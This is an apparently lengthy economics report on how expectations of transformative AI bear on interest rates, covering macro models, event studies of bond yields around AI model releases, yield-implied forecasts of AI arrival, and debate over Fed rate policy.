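Caballero's model offers an explanation of a rise and fall in real rates, but it has no money or price level, so it cannot be used to predict whether falling unit costs lead to deflation. Output in the example ends up 11 percent higher. Prices would fall by about 10 percent if total spending stayed the same and not at all if spending kept pace with output, but the real interest rate would be 2.6 percent in both cases.

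The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) comes closest to covering both phases in a single model. It uses a standard model of the American economy in which prices and wages adjust slowly. In the model, news that productivity will rise in a year raises spending and inflation at once, and the Fed raises its rate. When the gains arrive, the economy can produce more, inflation falls back towards 2 percent and the Fed can cut its rate. If the gains never arrive, growth slumps while inflation stays high.

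In the second phase of that model, inflation slows but prices never fall. Productivity rises on a fixed date however much firms invest, so the boom does not cause the gains that follow it. Higher productivity also raises the natural rate, whereas the real rate in Caballero's high state is lower than at the start. The Fed's cuts in the St. Louis Fed model reverse its earlier increases and do not indicate that capital has become permanently cheaper.

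In Melina and Villa's scenarios for the AI boom, investment raises inflation by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year. But they leave out any direct effect of AI on overall productivity, which could be the main reason for prices to fall later. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues also model inflation in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, and find that AI lowers inflation at first if people do not anticipate its gains.

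None of these models contains both a boom that creates its own productivity gains and a later fall in the price level. A model with both would have to keep Caballero's links from share prices to investment and from owners' wealth to saving. It would also need prices and wages that adjust slowly, so that the boom could cause inflation, and some account of how much of a fall in unit costs firms pass on to customers. Finally, it would need a central bank whose target determines how fast total spending grows. With a real rate of 2.6 percent, the nominal rate would end up at about 4.6 percent if the central bank kept inflation at 2 percent, or about 1.6 percent if it let prices fall by 1 percent a year.

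## How bond yields have moved on news about AI

So many things affect bond yields that their level in any one year is weak evidence about AI. Economists therefore use event studies, which measure how a price moves around the dates of a particular kind of news. News of faster AI progress should raise long-term real yields if investors expect AI to bring very fast growth, extinction or heavy demand for capital. It should lower them if investors expect AI to increase demand for safe assets or make the government a safer borrower. Yields have mostly fallen around releases from the leading AI companies, although they rose over the same years as a whole.

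### Thirty model releases

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its main model. Those four companies appeared most often near the top of Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes. Andrews and Farboodi tracked yields on Treasuries and TIPS from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks after the release.

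Yields began to fall before the releases, usually in the last 10 to 15 trading days. Leaks could explain some of this. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and the British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. But a week of early access for a few testers can't explain a fall that starts two or three weeks ahead, so either rumours spread earlier and more widely or something else moved yields. News that leaked before the window opened would make the measured effect too small.

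The windows also overlap, because 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025. A single day might come five days after one release and ten days before another. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression that treats the change in yields on such a day as the sum of two typical effects, one for each release. This works if all releases have similar effects and those effects can be added together. They acknowledge that the solution is imperfect.

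### Whether chance explains the fall

With only 30 dates, a few coincidences could produce a pattern. To check this, Andrews and Farboodi first use a permutation test. They draw 5,000 sets of random fake release dates, each with as many dates in each calendar year as there were real ones, and measure how yields changed around them. With a window of 30 days on either side of each date, about 100 of the 5,000 sets show a fall in the 10-year Treasury yield as large as the real one. Doubling that share, because an equally unusual rise would also have counted, gives a p-value of 0.04. The fake windows contain inflation reports and Fed meetings just as the real ones do, so the test accounts for other news as long as it doesn't cluster around AI releases.

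The permutation test assumes that release dates within a year are random, which is wrong if one company rushes out a model because a rival has just released one. The time-shift test avoids that assumption. It keeps the release dates fixed, including any clusters, and shifts the whole series of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. If releases matter, yields should fall more around the actual dates than in almost all of the shifted versions. This test assumes instead that daily changes in yields behaved the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025.

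The table gives p-values, adjusted for the number of maturities tested. Each is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields.

| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news on AI progress | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
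| 17 with good news on AI progress | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news on AI progress | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with bad news on AI progress | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Across all 30 releases, the evidence is fairly good over the shorter window and weak over the longer one. A longer window includes more unrelated news, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The shorter window was also the main one in the 2025 version of the paper, so Andrews and Farboodi didn't pick it to suit the new data.

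The result changes little if any single release date is left out. This includes 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and in a month when yields moved sharply. If two or three dates are removed, yields still fall around the good-news releases, but for some combinations the fall is no longer statistically significant. At longer maturities, the fall also remains after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

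### Good and bad news about AI progress

Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, to sort the releases into good and bad news about the pace of AI. One Metaculus question asks when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on a set of knowledge tests. Andrews and Farboodi counted a release as good news if the median forecast date was earlier 15 trading days after the release than 15 trading days before it, and as bad news if the date was later.

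Yields fell clearly only around the good-news releases. That doesn't prove that the two groups differ, since a group can miss statistical significance merely because it is small. A separate test ranks the releases by how far the forecast moved and by the change in yields, then correlates the two rankings. For 10-year TIPS, the correlation is 0.61 over the shorter window, so yields tended to fall most when forecasters brought their dates forward most. Over the longer window, it is only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

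Chow and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite for news that transformative AI is coming sooner. TIPS yields fell most at the shorter maturities, which also fits poorly with an expected surge in demand for capital, whether or not rates fall afterwards.

Bad news did not raise yields, although it should have if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On a second Metaculus question, whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points around the supposedly bad ones. However, the probability was already above 95 percent by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise further, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the first year.

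The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price did not move unusually around the releases, except for short periods early in the window.

### From yields to beliefs

To work out what investors might have been thinking, Andrews and Farboodi use forward rates, which are the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for some later period. They look at real forward rates that start ten years ahead, on the assumption that AI's effect on long-run growth has begun by then. Their formula resembles the one that Chow and colleagues use:

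forward rate = ρ + p + γg − ½γ²σ²h

Here h is the length in years of the period that begins ten years from now, and σ² is uncertainty about the long-run growth rate. Uncertainty is multiplied by h because an error about the growth rate compounds. News that changes expected growth, g, or the chance of an extreme outcome, p, therefore shifts all the forward rates by the same amount, while news that changes uncertainty moves the rates for longer periods more.

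Forward rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points more around the average release than on other dates, with no clear tilt, so greater uncertainty does not seem to explain the fall. If lower expected growth explains all of it and γ is 2, the average release reduced expected annual growth by 0.098 ÷ 2 = 0.049 points. If a lower chance of extreme outcomes, which include both extinction and unlimited abundance, explains all of it, the average release reduced their yearly probability by 0.098 points.

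The second explanation is incomplete. Extinction would make a Treasury and a TIPS of the same maturity equally worthless, so a change in its probability would leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. But Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS at maturities of nine years or more, which suggests that investors also lowered their expectations of inflation.

Added together, the effects of all 30 releases would imply that expected annual growth fell by 1.47 percentage points, or that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 points. Because a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have had to put that chance at 2.93 percent a year or more at the start, which is at least about 45 percent over 20 years. The totals are probably too large, because they count many days more than once. Thirty windows of 60 trading days make 1,800 days, but the whole period contains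 little more than 800.

The estimated drop in expected growth also depends heavily on γ. It would be 0.18 points per release instead of 0.049 if γ were about 0.53, the value from Chow and colleagues' cross-country data. The calculation treats the economy as a single saver, but yields could fall even while investors expect faster growth, because workers fear for their wages or because public finances look safer. The price of insurance against an American default showed no clear response to the releases, which is weak evidence against the public-finances explanation.

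### What changed after the 2025 version

In September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi had only 15 usable releases, all from 2023 and 2024, by five companies including DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory. They compared median changes in yields, used only the permutation test and did not separate good news from bad. Their results implied that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.208 points per release, more than twice the newer estimate.

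One result in that version helps to explain what the later one measures. Yields moved by ordinary amounts around releases, but more often downwards. Andrews and Farboodi had expected unusually large moves in both directions, as investors learned whether AI was ahead of schedule or behind it.

They also changed some dates from the 2025 list. They moved Grok 1.5 from March to May 2024, replaced the full release of o1 in December 2024 with the preview in September, and moved Gemini 2.0 from 11 December 2024 to 30 January 2025. Christensen and Rudebusch moved Gemini 2.0 back after checking Google's own record of changes. A study with so few events is sensitive to such choices, though none of them is unreasonable. The dollar fell significantly around releases in the 2025 version but shows no strong pattern in the 2026 one.

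### Open-weight releases

Nearly all the models in these samples are closed, which means customers can use them only through the company that made them. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases, adding companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Long-term Treasury yields fell by roughly 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open-weight release. When he pooled all 47, the effect was close to zero.

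If investors respond to AI progress in general, the pooled figure is the relevant one, and no enormous cumulative change in their beliefs needs explaining. The result was less dramatic when Andrews and Farboodi extended their own list with 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek. Yields still fell around the good-news dates, though with less statistical significance.

Björkegren offers several reasons why open models might raise yields. He cites research finding that open models cost 70 to 90 percent less to use than closed ones of similar ability. Many kinds of firm can adapt them, and some may borrow to train their own versions or build private computing clusters. Investors might also expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or to be more dangerous. On 30-year bonds, the gap between open and closed releases is 0.27 to 0.30 percentage points for ordinary Treasuries but only 0.15 to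 0.18 for TIPS, so changes in expected inflation, or in the premium for inflation risk, account for roughly two-fifths of the gap for ordinary Treasuries.

Open models usually perform worse than the best closed ones, and many come from China, but neither difference explains the result. The direction of the Metaculus forecast, which mattered so much in Andrews and Farboodi's study, does not explain it either. But half of the releases in Björkegren's sample are of a kind that Andrews and Farboodi's sample mostly excludes.

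The evidence that yields fall around closed releases is stronger than the evidence that they rise around open ones. In five-day windows, and after controls for other news, the rise is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Some of the rise may also follow arithmetically from the fall around closed releases. The 10-year yield was no lower in 2025 than in late 2022, so if it fell around closed releases, it must have risen on other days. Open releases that happened to come on those days would appear to raise yields even if investors ignored them. Björkegren's regression allows for a steady trend, but there are so many overlapping windows that few ordinary days are left for estimating it.

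### Explaining the rise in the natural rate

Christensen and Rudebusch start from the opposite fact, that real interest rates have risen since 2020, and ask which kinds of news could have caused the rise. Estimating the natural rate from a bond yield requires removing the term premium and, for TIPS, often some compensation for being harder to sell than ordinary Treasuries. Statistical models separate these parts by using the way yields of different maturities move together to forecast short-term rates. The natural rate is then the average real short-term rate that investors expect from five to ten years ahead.

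Christensen and Rudebusch use four such models, two based on both Treasuries and TIPS and two on TIPS alone. On a given day, the estimates can differ by about a percentage point, which is as much as the whole rise the two researchers are trying to explain. But all four show a similar increase from their low points in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. Each model gives a new estimate every day, so the researchers could add up the changes in three-day windows around 52 dates with budget news, 26 AI releases and every scheduled Fed meeting.

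| | Average change in the natural rate (percentage points) | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 | +0.96 to +1.47 |
| Budget news | +0.23 | +0.17 to +0.34 |
| AI releases | −0.28 | −0.35 to −0.23 |
| Fed meetings | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.06 |

Budget news explains at most about a fifth of the rise. That estimate is not statistically significant, and it is probably too high because Christensen and Rudebusch deliberately chose a long list of budget dates. The fall in the natural rate around AI releases is significant at the 10 percent level in three of the four models, and no one or two dates account for it. The 10-year TIPS yield dropped by a total of 0.97 percentage points in the AI windows, and less than a third of that drop was a fall in the natural rate. The rest came from lower premiums or from lower expected rates over the next few years.

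Christensen and Rudebusch looked at Fed meetings because Hillenbrand had found that nearly the entire fall in long-term yields between 1989 and 2021 came within three days of a Fed meeting. Investors might therefore wait for the Fed before acting on what they have learned about AI or the budget. If so, the rise in the natural rate should appear around Fed meetings, but since 2020 it hasn't. Together, the three kinds of news lowered the natural rate by 0.28 percentage points, which leaves a rise of more than 1.4 points on the remaining days if the windows around the news don't overlap much. Christensen and Rudebusch call this a puzzle. Natural rates seem to have risen in many countries, so they suspect global causes, such as changes in saving and investment or barriers to trade and finance.

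They prefer three-day windows because investors with money at stake have good reason to react quickly, and because unrelated news can contaminate windows of 31 or 61 days. The Fed meets eight times a year, for example, so a 31-day window contains about one meeting on average. But investors do not always react to AI quickly. Björkegren notes that Nvidia's shares plunged on 27 January 2025 in a sell-off that reporters attributed to a DeepSeek model released a week earlier. Kung and colleagues report that the 10-year yield fell by 0.066 percentage points in three-day windows around 17 releases and by 0.09 points in fifteen-day windows, so much of the move, but not all, was quick. Because yields fell over both short and long windows, the choice of window is less likely to have produced the result.

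The 10-year Treasury yield fell by 0.99 percentage points in the windows around AI releases in this period, but it fell by even more, 1.35 points, in those around Fed meetings. To account for this, Andrews and Farboodi drew their fake release dates from the dates of Fed meetings. At long maturities, the fall around good-news AI releases was still unusually large by comparison.

### Falling around releases while rising overall

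Yields can fall around every AI release and still rise over the years, because most days are not close to a release. Between January 2020 and September 2025, Christensen and Rudebusch count 75 trading days inside the AI windows and 1,356 outside them. The 10-year Treasury yield fell by an average of 0.0132 points a day inside and rose by 0.0024 points a day outside:

75 × (−0.0132) + 1,356 × 0.0024 = −0.99 + 3.25 = +2.26 points

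Yields rose overall because the small daily rise lasted 18 times as long as the much larger daily fall. Much of the rise also came before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and there were no AI dates to count in that earlier period.

AI could be responsible for some of the rise between releases. A release changes yields only to the extent that it surprises investors, and much of the news about AI investment arrives on other days, when companies report their spending plans or sell bonds. An article from the Dallas Fed (2026) cites forecasts that companies would issue about $300 billion of highly rated AI-related bonds in 2026. These might add as much interest-rate risk as $360 billion of ten-year bonds, about an eighth of what new Treasuries add, and investors may want higher yields for taking on that risk. In May 2026, the 30-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2007, and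 analysts quoted in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) partly blamed AI investment, along with fears of inflation and changing expectations about the Fed. An event study of model releases would miss any increase of this kind, so it can't measure AI's total effect on interest rates.

None of the three bond studies covers a release from 2026, so the closest evidence comes from shares. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by leading AI companies, with data up to April 2026, and finds that the shares most sensitive to AI did better than the least sensitive ones in the days around a release. Investors evidently still treated new models as news about which firms would profit. But some shares can gain relative to others whether interest rates rise or fall, so this result doesn't show whether Treasury yields still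 dropped around releases once AI companies were borrowing on this scale.

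## What interest rates imply about when transformative AI will arrive

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wanted to know what investors expected about AI, whereas event studies try to measure how those expectations change. In a January 2023 post, they pointed out that long-term real interest rates were far lower than their theory predicts for a market that expects transformative AI. The American 30-year real yield ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4 percent. They concluded that either transformative AI was far off, or markets were wrong and anyone who knew better could profit.

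They leaned towards the first conclusion because of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information, so nobody can reliably use that information to beat the market. One of their examples is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, after which the responsible firm's shares seem to have fallen the most, before any official finding. Another is the economist Armen Alchian, who inferred in 1954 from lithium producers' share prices that the new hydrogen bombs contained lithium. But both cases concern facts that some people already knew, whereas nobody yet knows what the economy will look like in 2050. The hypothesis is also hard to test without assuming a theory of how prices are set. For example, low yields are evidence that investors doubt transformative AI will arrive soon only if expecting it would raise yields.

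By 31 March 2026, the 30-year real yield had risen to 2.75 percent. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms, and that the rise since the pandemic was probably due to monetary policy. He concluded that investors were not confidently predicting 30 percent growth in the next five or ten years, and maybe not in the next 20. This was a weaker claim than the title of the 2023 post, which was that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Nominal 30-year yields peaked in May 2026, but investors also feared inflation, so the peak doesn't show that real yields rose further.

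### From a yield to a probability

Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 30 years. Impatience is 1 percent, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. If AI arrives, growth jumps to 30 percent from year 15. The consumption-smoothing formula gives today's value of one unit paid in year 30:

without AI: e^(−(0.30 + 30 × 0.02)) = e^(−0.9) = 0.407

with AI: e^(−(0.30 + 15 × 0.02 + 15 × 0.30)) = e^(−5.1) = 0.006

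The bond's price is the average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of transformative AI is 20 percent, the price is 0.8 × 0.407 + 0.2 × 0.006 = 0.326. A bond that grows from 0.326 to 1 in 30 years yields 3.7 percent a year.

| Chance of AI in year 15 | Price of the bond | 30-year yield | Average rate implied for years 15 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.407 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
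| 20% | 0.326 | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 0.206 | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 0.046 | 10.3% | 17.5% |
| 100% | 0.006 | 17.0% | 31.0% |

Certainty that AI will arrive adds 14 percentage points to a 30-year bond's yearly yield, but a 50 percent chance adds only 2.3, because the bond keeps its full value if AI doesn't arrive. Even if AI made the payment worthless, a 50 percent chance of AI could at most halve the bond's price, which would add 2.3 points to the yield. Faster growth after AI arrives would hardly change this increase, and neither would extinction. In the model that Chow and colleagues used, raising the chance that AI is unaligned from 0 to 100 percent increases the 30-year rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

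Working backwards from a yield to a probability is much harder. In the example, a yield of 2.75 percent is below the 3 percent that would hold without AI, so it implies no chance of AI. If γ is instead 0.53, as in the cross-country data, the yield without AI is 2.1 percent, and 2.75 percent implies a 21 percent chance. Chow and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2023, when their model predicted a yield of 2.8 percent without AI and the actual yield was 1.6 percent. They considered the predicted change more informative than the predicted level. But a 20 percent chance of AI changes the yield by only 0.7 points, less than the model's 1.2-point error in the level.

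Falling prices could also distort the yield. American TIPS repay at least their original face value, even if the price level drops. Suppose the true real rate is 3 percent and investors expect prices to fall by 1 percent a year for 30 years. They would pay extra for this guarantee when buying a new TIPS, so its quoted yield would be only about 2 percent. The distortion is probably small while central banks aim for 2 percent inflation, but it would matter if they let AI push prices down.

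### Arrival dates and forward rates

For their main estimate, Chow and colleagues used yearly probabilities based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts: a 2 percent chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, 3 percent until 2036 and 4 percent until 2052. They estimated a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9 percent, about three percentage points higher than without AI. As a rule of thumb, if AI would wipe out most of a bond's value, lenders want extra interest roughly equal to the yearly chance that it arrives. Cotra's yearly chances average a little over 3 percent, which explains the increase.

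The same rule explains their most dramatic figures. A 50 percent chance of AI within five years raises the 30-year rate by 13 percentage points, and a 50 percent chance within ten years raises it by 6.5. Both calculations assume that the yearly chance stays the same afterwards, so in the five-year case AI is about 98 percent likely to arrive before the bond matures. If investors instead think that AI will arrive within five years or never, a 50 percent chance adds only about 2.3 percentage points.

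Forward rates show more clearly than yields when investors expect a change. In the example, yields up to 15 years stay at 3 percent, so the whole rise in the 30-year yield comes from the second half of the bond's life, where the average forward rate rises by twice as much. With a 50 percent chance of AI, the one-year forward rate is 16 percent for the first year after the arrival date but only 3.5 percent for year 30. By then a payment is worth almost nothing in the world with AI, so its price depends on the world without it. A widely expected date would therefore appear as a hump in one-year forward rates. If investors disagreed about the date, the hump would be lower and wider.

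Halperin gave Benzell and Fradkin real yields of about 1.8 percent for ten years and 2.6 percent for 30. Together they imply an average rate for years 10 to 30 of:

(30 × 2.6 − 10 × 1.8) ÷ 20 = 3.0 percent

That is 1.2 points more than the rate for the first ten years. Some of the gap could reflect AI, but an ordinary term premium could account for all of it.

Shorter-term bonds provide better evidence about AI that arrives soon. If investors saw a 20 percent chance of 30 percent growth starting in year 5, the 10-year yield in the example would rise from 3 to 4.6 percent. The actual 10-year yield was in line with the previous 25 years. If the formula is right, this is good evidence that investors did not confidently expect explosive growth within about five years, but much weaker evidence about whether they expected it in the 2040s.

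Halperin expects transformative AI sooner than interest rates seem to imply. He told Benzell and Fradkin that he saw a 10 to 15 percent chance of things "getting really crazy" before 2030 and a 50 to 80 percent chance between 2035 and 2050. If every investor used the midpoints of those ranges and expected 30 percent growth, the 30-year yield in the example would be roughly 7.5 percent. He relies more on trends in AI and treats interest rates as a sanity check, mainly on the shortest forecasts.

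### The same yield under rival models

The formula is only one account of how AI affects interest rates. The table compares a 30-year real yield of 2.75 percent with the models from earlier sections.

| Model | Effect on yields if investors expect transformative AI soon | Strength of the evidence against early AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues: everyone shares the growth | Large rise if investors are confident, small rise if they see a 20% chance | Strong against confident forecasts, weak against the rest |
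| Maresca (2025): households race to own capital | 30-year yield of 12% or more | Strong |
| Wachter and Wachter: growth comes in rare jumps | Rise of about half a point | Weak |
| Caballero: rates rise in the boom and fall later | Five-year yield rises, 30-year yield may not move | Almost none |
| Trammell: new goods keep money valuable | No change from growth, a rise from extinction risk | None against a boom |
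| Maresca (2026): workers can buy only safe assets | Slight fall | None |

Uncertainty about which model is right weakens the evidence further. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that investors expect AI soon. Under the first model, yields this low might be ten times as likely if investors don't expect AI soon as if they do, which would reduce the estimate to about 9 percent. Under the last model, low yields are equally likely either way, which leaves the estimate at 50 percent. Someone who gives the two models equal weight should reduce it only to about 35 percent. In a 2026 abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution, Maresca accordingly advises caution in using long yields to measure what markets expect from AGI. Chow and colleagues also presented their argument as one model among several to consider, though they thought it was the best evidence from outside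 the field of AI.

Investors' beliefs could be wrong even if interest rates measured them perfectly. Their accuracy depends partly on whether better-informed people can make money from trades that correct the price.

### Whether anyone could profit from being right

An investor who expects rates to rise can short a long-term bond, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later at a lower price. If the 30-year real yield rose from 2.75 to 5.3 percent, the price of the bond in the example would fall by more than half. Chow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a three-percentage-point rise in rates at maturities beyond ten years would reduce the value of US government debt by about $1 trillion. They doubted that professional investors would pass up so much money.

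Critics replied that traders may never have thought about how AI affects interest rates. A price combines what traders believe, so if few of them have a view on this, bond yields contain little information about it. Chow and colleagues answered that every investor with an edge has noticed something others have missed. They also pointed to prominent investors who did take advanced AI seriously, such as Masayoshi Son, who raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund because he expected superintelligence by 2047. But Son's fund bought stakes in technology companies, which does much less to correct bond prices than selling bonds short.

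Short selling also costs more the longer the position is held. One investor who examined the trade in early 2023 found that borrowing shares in a fund of long-term TIPS cost between 4 and 6.4 percent a year. At 5 percent, ten years of fees would use up most of the gain if the share price halved. A trader who correctly expects transformative AI in 2040 therefore gains little from selling short in 2026 unless other investors reach the same view much sooner.

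A trader who bets on higher yields can also lose money before yields rise. If the 30-year yield fell by one percentage point, the bond's price would rise by about 35 percent. A trader who had sold short $100 million of these bonds with $30 million of capital would lose all of that capital, and the broker would close the trade before AI could push yields up. Fund managers face a similar limit, because clients may withdraw their money after a few bad years.

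The trade has done well. The rise in the 30-year real yield from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.75 percent in March 2026 would cut the price of such a bond by 29 percent. But if Halperin is right that monetary policy caused most of the rise, it also produced most of the profit for traders who bet on AI.

A bet on extinction pays off only if other investors become worried before it happens, so Chow and colleagues also suggested borrowing, which doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at zero interest expects to repay $5 on average. Chow and colleagues proposed that philanthropists who expect transformative AI soon borrow to fund AI safety work.

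Few people can borrow on those terms, though, and the gain from doing so is small. Suppose a household has $5 million to spend over 50 years, at zero interest and with γ at 1. It would normally spend $100,000 a year. If it learns that there is a 50 percent chance of the world ending in five years, its best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year until then and, if it survives, $91,000 a year afterwards. Changing plans benefits the household only as much as a 3 percent increase in its spending every year would. The interest on an ordinary loan could easily cancel that benefit, so even people who are convinced of the risk might not borrow enough to move interest rates.

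A direct bet on AI would avoid some of these problems. Halperin complained to Benzell and Fradkin that no long-term prediction market exists for advanced AI. Metaculus collects forecasts, but its users don't lose money when they are wrong. The best market he knew of was on whether AI would pass a demanding Turing test by 2030. Chow and colleagues had suggested bonds or swaps whose payments depend on GDP, which would reveal expected growth without requiring any theory of interest rates.

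### When expensive capital delays AI

Interest rates could also affect when transformative AI arrives. Benzell told Halperin he had once worried that people anticipating AI would save so much less that interest rates would rise sharply and too little investment would remain for the economy to grow quickly.

In the supply and demand example from the start of this report, investment during the data-centre boom was $1,100 billion a year, and it fell to $1,050 billion when households saved $100 billion less at every interest rate. If AI's arrival required $11 trillion of such investment, that fall would lengthen the build-out from ten years to about 10.5. If households saved $1,000 billion less, the interest rate would reach 14 percent, investment would fall to $600 billion a year, and the build-out would take about 18 years.

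Higher interest rates do not slow AI if they come from higher demand for AI capital. In that case, firms expect to earn more from each data centre, so they invest more despite the higher rate, as they did at the start of the example. But if rates rise because people save less, they could slow AI, probably mainly by holding back the electricity supply, because higher rates reduce investment in power plants more than in short-lived chips.

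This feedback makes yields even harder to interpret. Investors who understood it would expect AI somewhat later than investors who ignored it, and would accept a lower long-term yield. And if bond investors wrongly doubt that AI is coming, they will lend at lower rates, which helps AI companies build it sooner.

Most of the models discussed so far leave this out, because they take AI's arrival dates from forecasters or let AI firms raise any amount of capital at a fixed return. Caballero's model includes it, but the high state in that model falls far short of transformative AI.

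### What economists forecast directly

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people directly what they expected, which avoided the problem of interpreting prices. Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and 13 co-authors, including Halperin, ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work and does years of research in months or days. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person.

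The table gives the economists' average probabilities and their median forecasts. The growth figures for the slow and moderate scenarios come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

| AI progress by 2030 | Probability | Yearly GDP growth by 2050 | Yearly growth in labour productivity by 2050 | Labour's share of output in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 52% |
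| Moderate | 47% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 50% |
| Rapid | 14% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 45% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% | 2.5% | 50% |

If these economists are right, interest rates would reveal little about AI progress. They expect growth to differ by only 1.5 percentage points between the slow and rapid scenarios. That would move the real rate by 1.5 points if γ is 1 and by 0.8 points if it is 0.53. Investors could be certain that machines will outdo people at most work by 2030 and still accept long-term yields close to today's. A low yield is evidence against explosive growth, and against AI's early arrival only to the extent that it would cause such growth.

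The survey suggests that forecasters disagree mainly about how AI's abilities would affect the economy. According to Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* (2026), different views about those abilities account for only a tiny fraction of the variation in growth forecasts for 2030, while different views about their economic effects account for about 16 percent, roughly 50 times as much. The AI experts expected more growth than the economists did, with a median forecast of 5.3 percent for 2050 in the rapid scenario. Some individual forecasts were well above 10 percent, but no group's median came near 30 percent.

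The prizes were for well-reasoned explanations, not accurate forecasts, so the economists had no financial incentive to be right. The sample was small, and the answers don't reflect any AI developments since February 2026. The main results include no forecasts of inflation or interest rates, although Money and Banking says the respondents also forecast prices. The survey therefore doesn't directly test whether economists expect AI's lower unit costs to reduce prices.

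Money and Banking points to two quicker signals than bond yields. By 2030, the economists expect AI to assist with 8 percent of working hours in the slow scenario and 24 percent in the rapid one, and to use 2.3 percent of American electricity in the slow scenario and 7.4 percent in the rapid one. Money and Banking recommends that the Fed follow both measures, since unemployment would barely differ between the scenarios by then.

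## Whether central banks should cut or raise rates before the productivity gains arrive

Central banks have to set interest rates before anyone knows how much AI will add to output. In 2026, Kevin Warsh and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected AI to expand what the economy can produce, which would let the Fed cut rates without causing inflation. But Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, thought that people who expected those gains would spend more before the gains arrived, so rates might have to rise first.

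### The case for lower rates

Dudley (2026), a former president of the New York Fed, wrote in *AI Is No Excuse for the Fed to Cut Interest Rates* that Bessent and Warsh wanted the Fed to cut rates immediately in anticipation of the extra capacity from AI, instead of relying on forecasting models built on pre-AI data. He doubted that most of the Fed's policymakers would agree.

In a December 2025 interview, quoted in GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Warsh called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes" and said that productivity gains come before wage gains. The order matters because central banks often treat fast wage growth as a warning of inflation. If output per hour has already risen as fast as pay, unit labour costs have not risen, and a central bank that raises rates in response to the wage growth holds back pay for no good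 reason.

The policy rate rule from the start of this report shows how large a cut the argument could justify. The economist John Taylor's original version sets the rate at r* plus inflation, then adds half of the amount by which inflation exceeds its target and half of the percentage by which output exceeds capacity. Suppose AI raises the economy's capacity by 1 percent and spending stays the same. Output is then 1 percent below capacity, and the rule lowers the policy rate by 0.5 points. If cheaper production also lowers inflation by half a point, the rate falls by another 0.75 points, because each point of inflation moves it by 1.5 points, and the total cut is 1.25 points. Rate changes take a year or more to have their full effect on inflation, so a central bank that was confident about the extra capacity could reasonably begin cutting before it arrived.

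This calculation leaves r* alone and assumes that nobody spends more in the meantime. Most of the objections concern those two assumptions.

### The Greenspan episode

Supporters of early cuts often cite Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006. In the mid-1990s, unemployment was falling and wages were rising, which would normally lead a central bank to raise rates. Official data did not show productivity growing any faster. But profits were strong and inflation was falling, so Greenspan concluded that firms were getting more out of each worker than the statistics showed. He argued against raising rates, and later data showed he was right about productivity.

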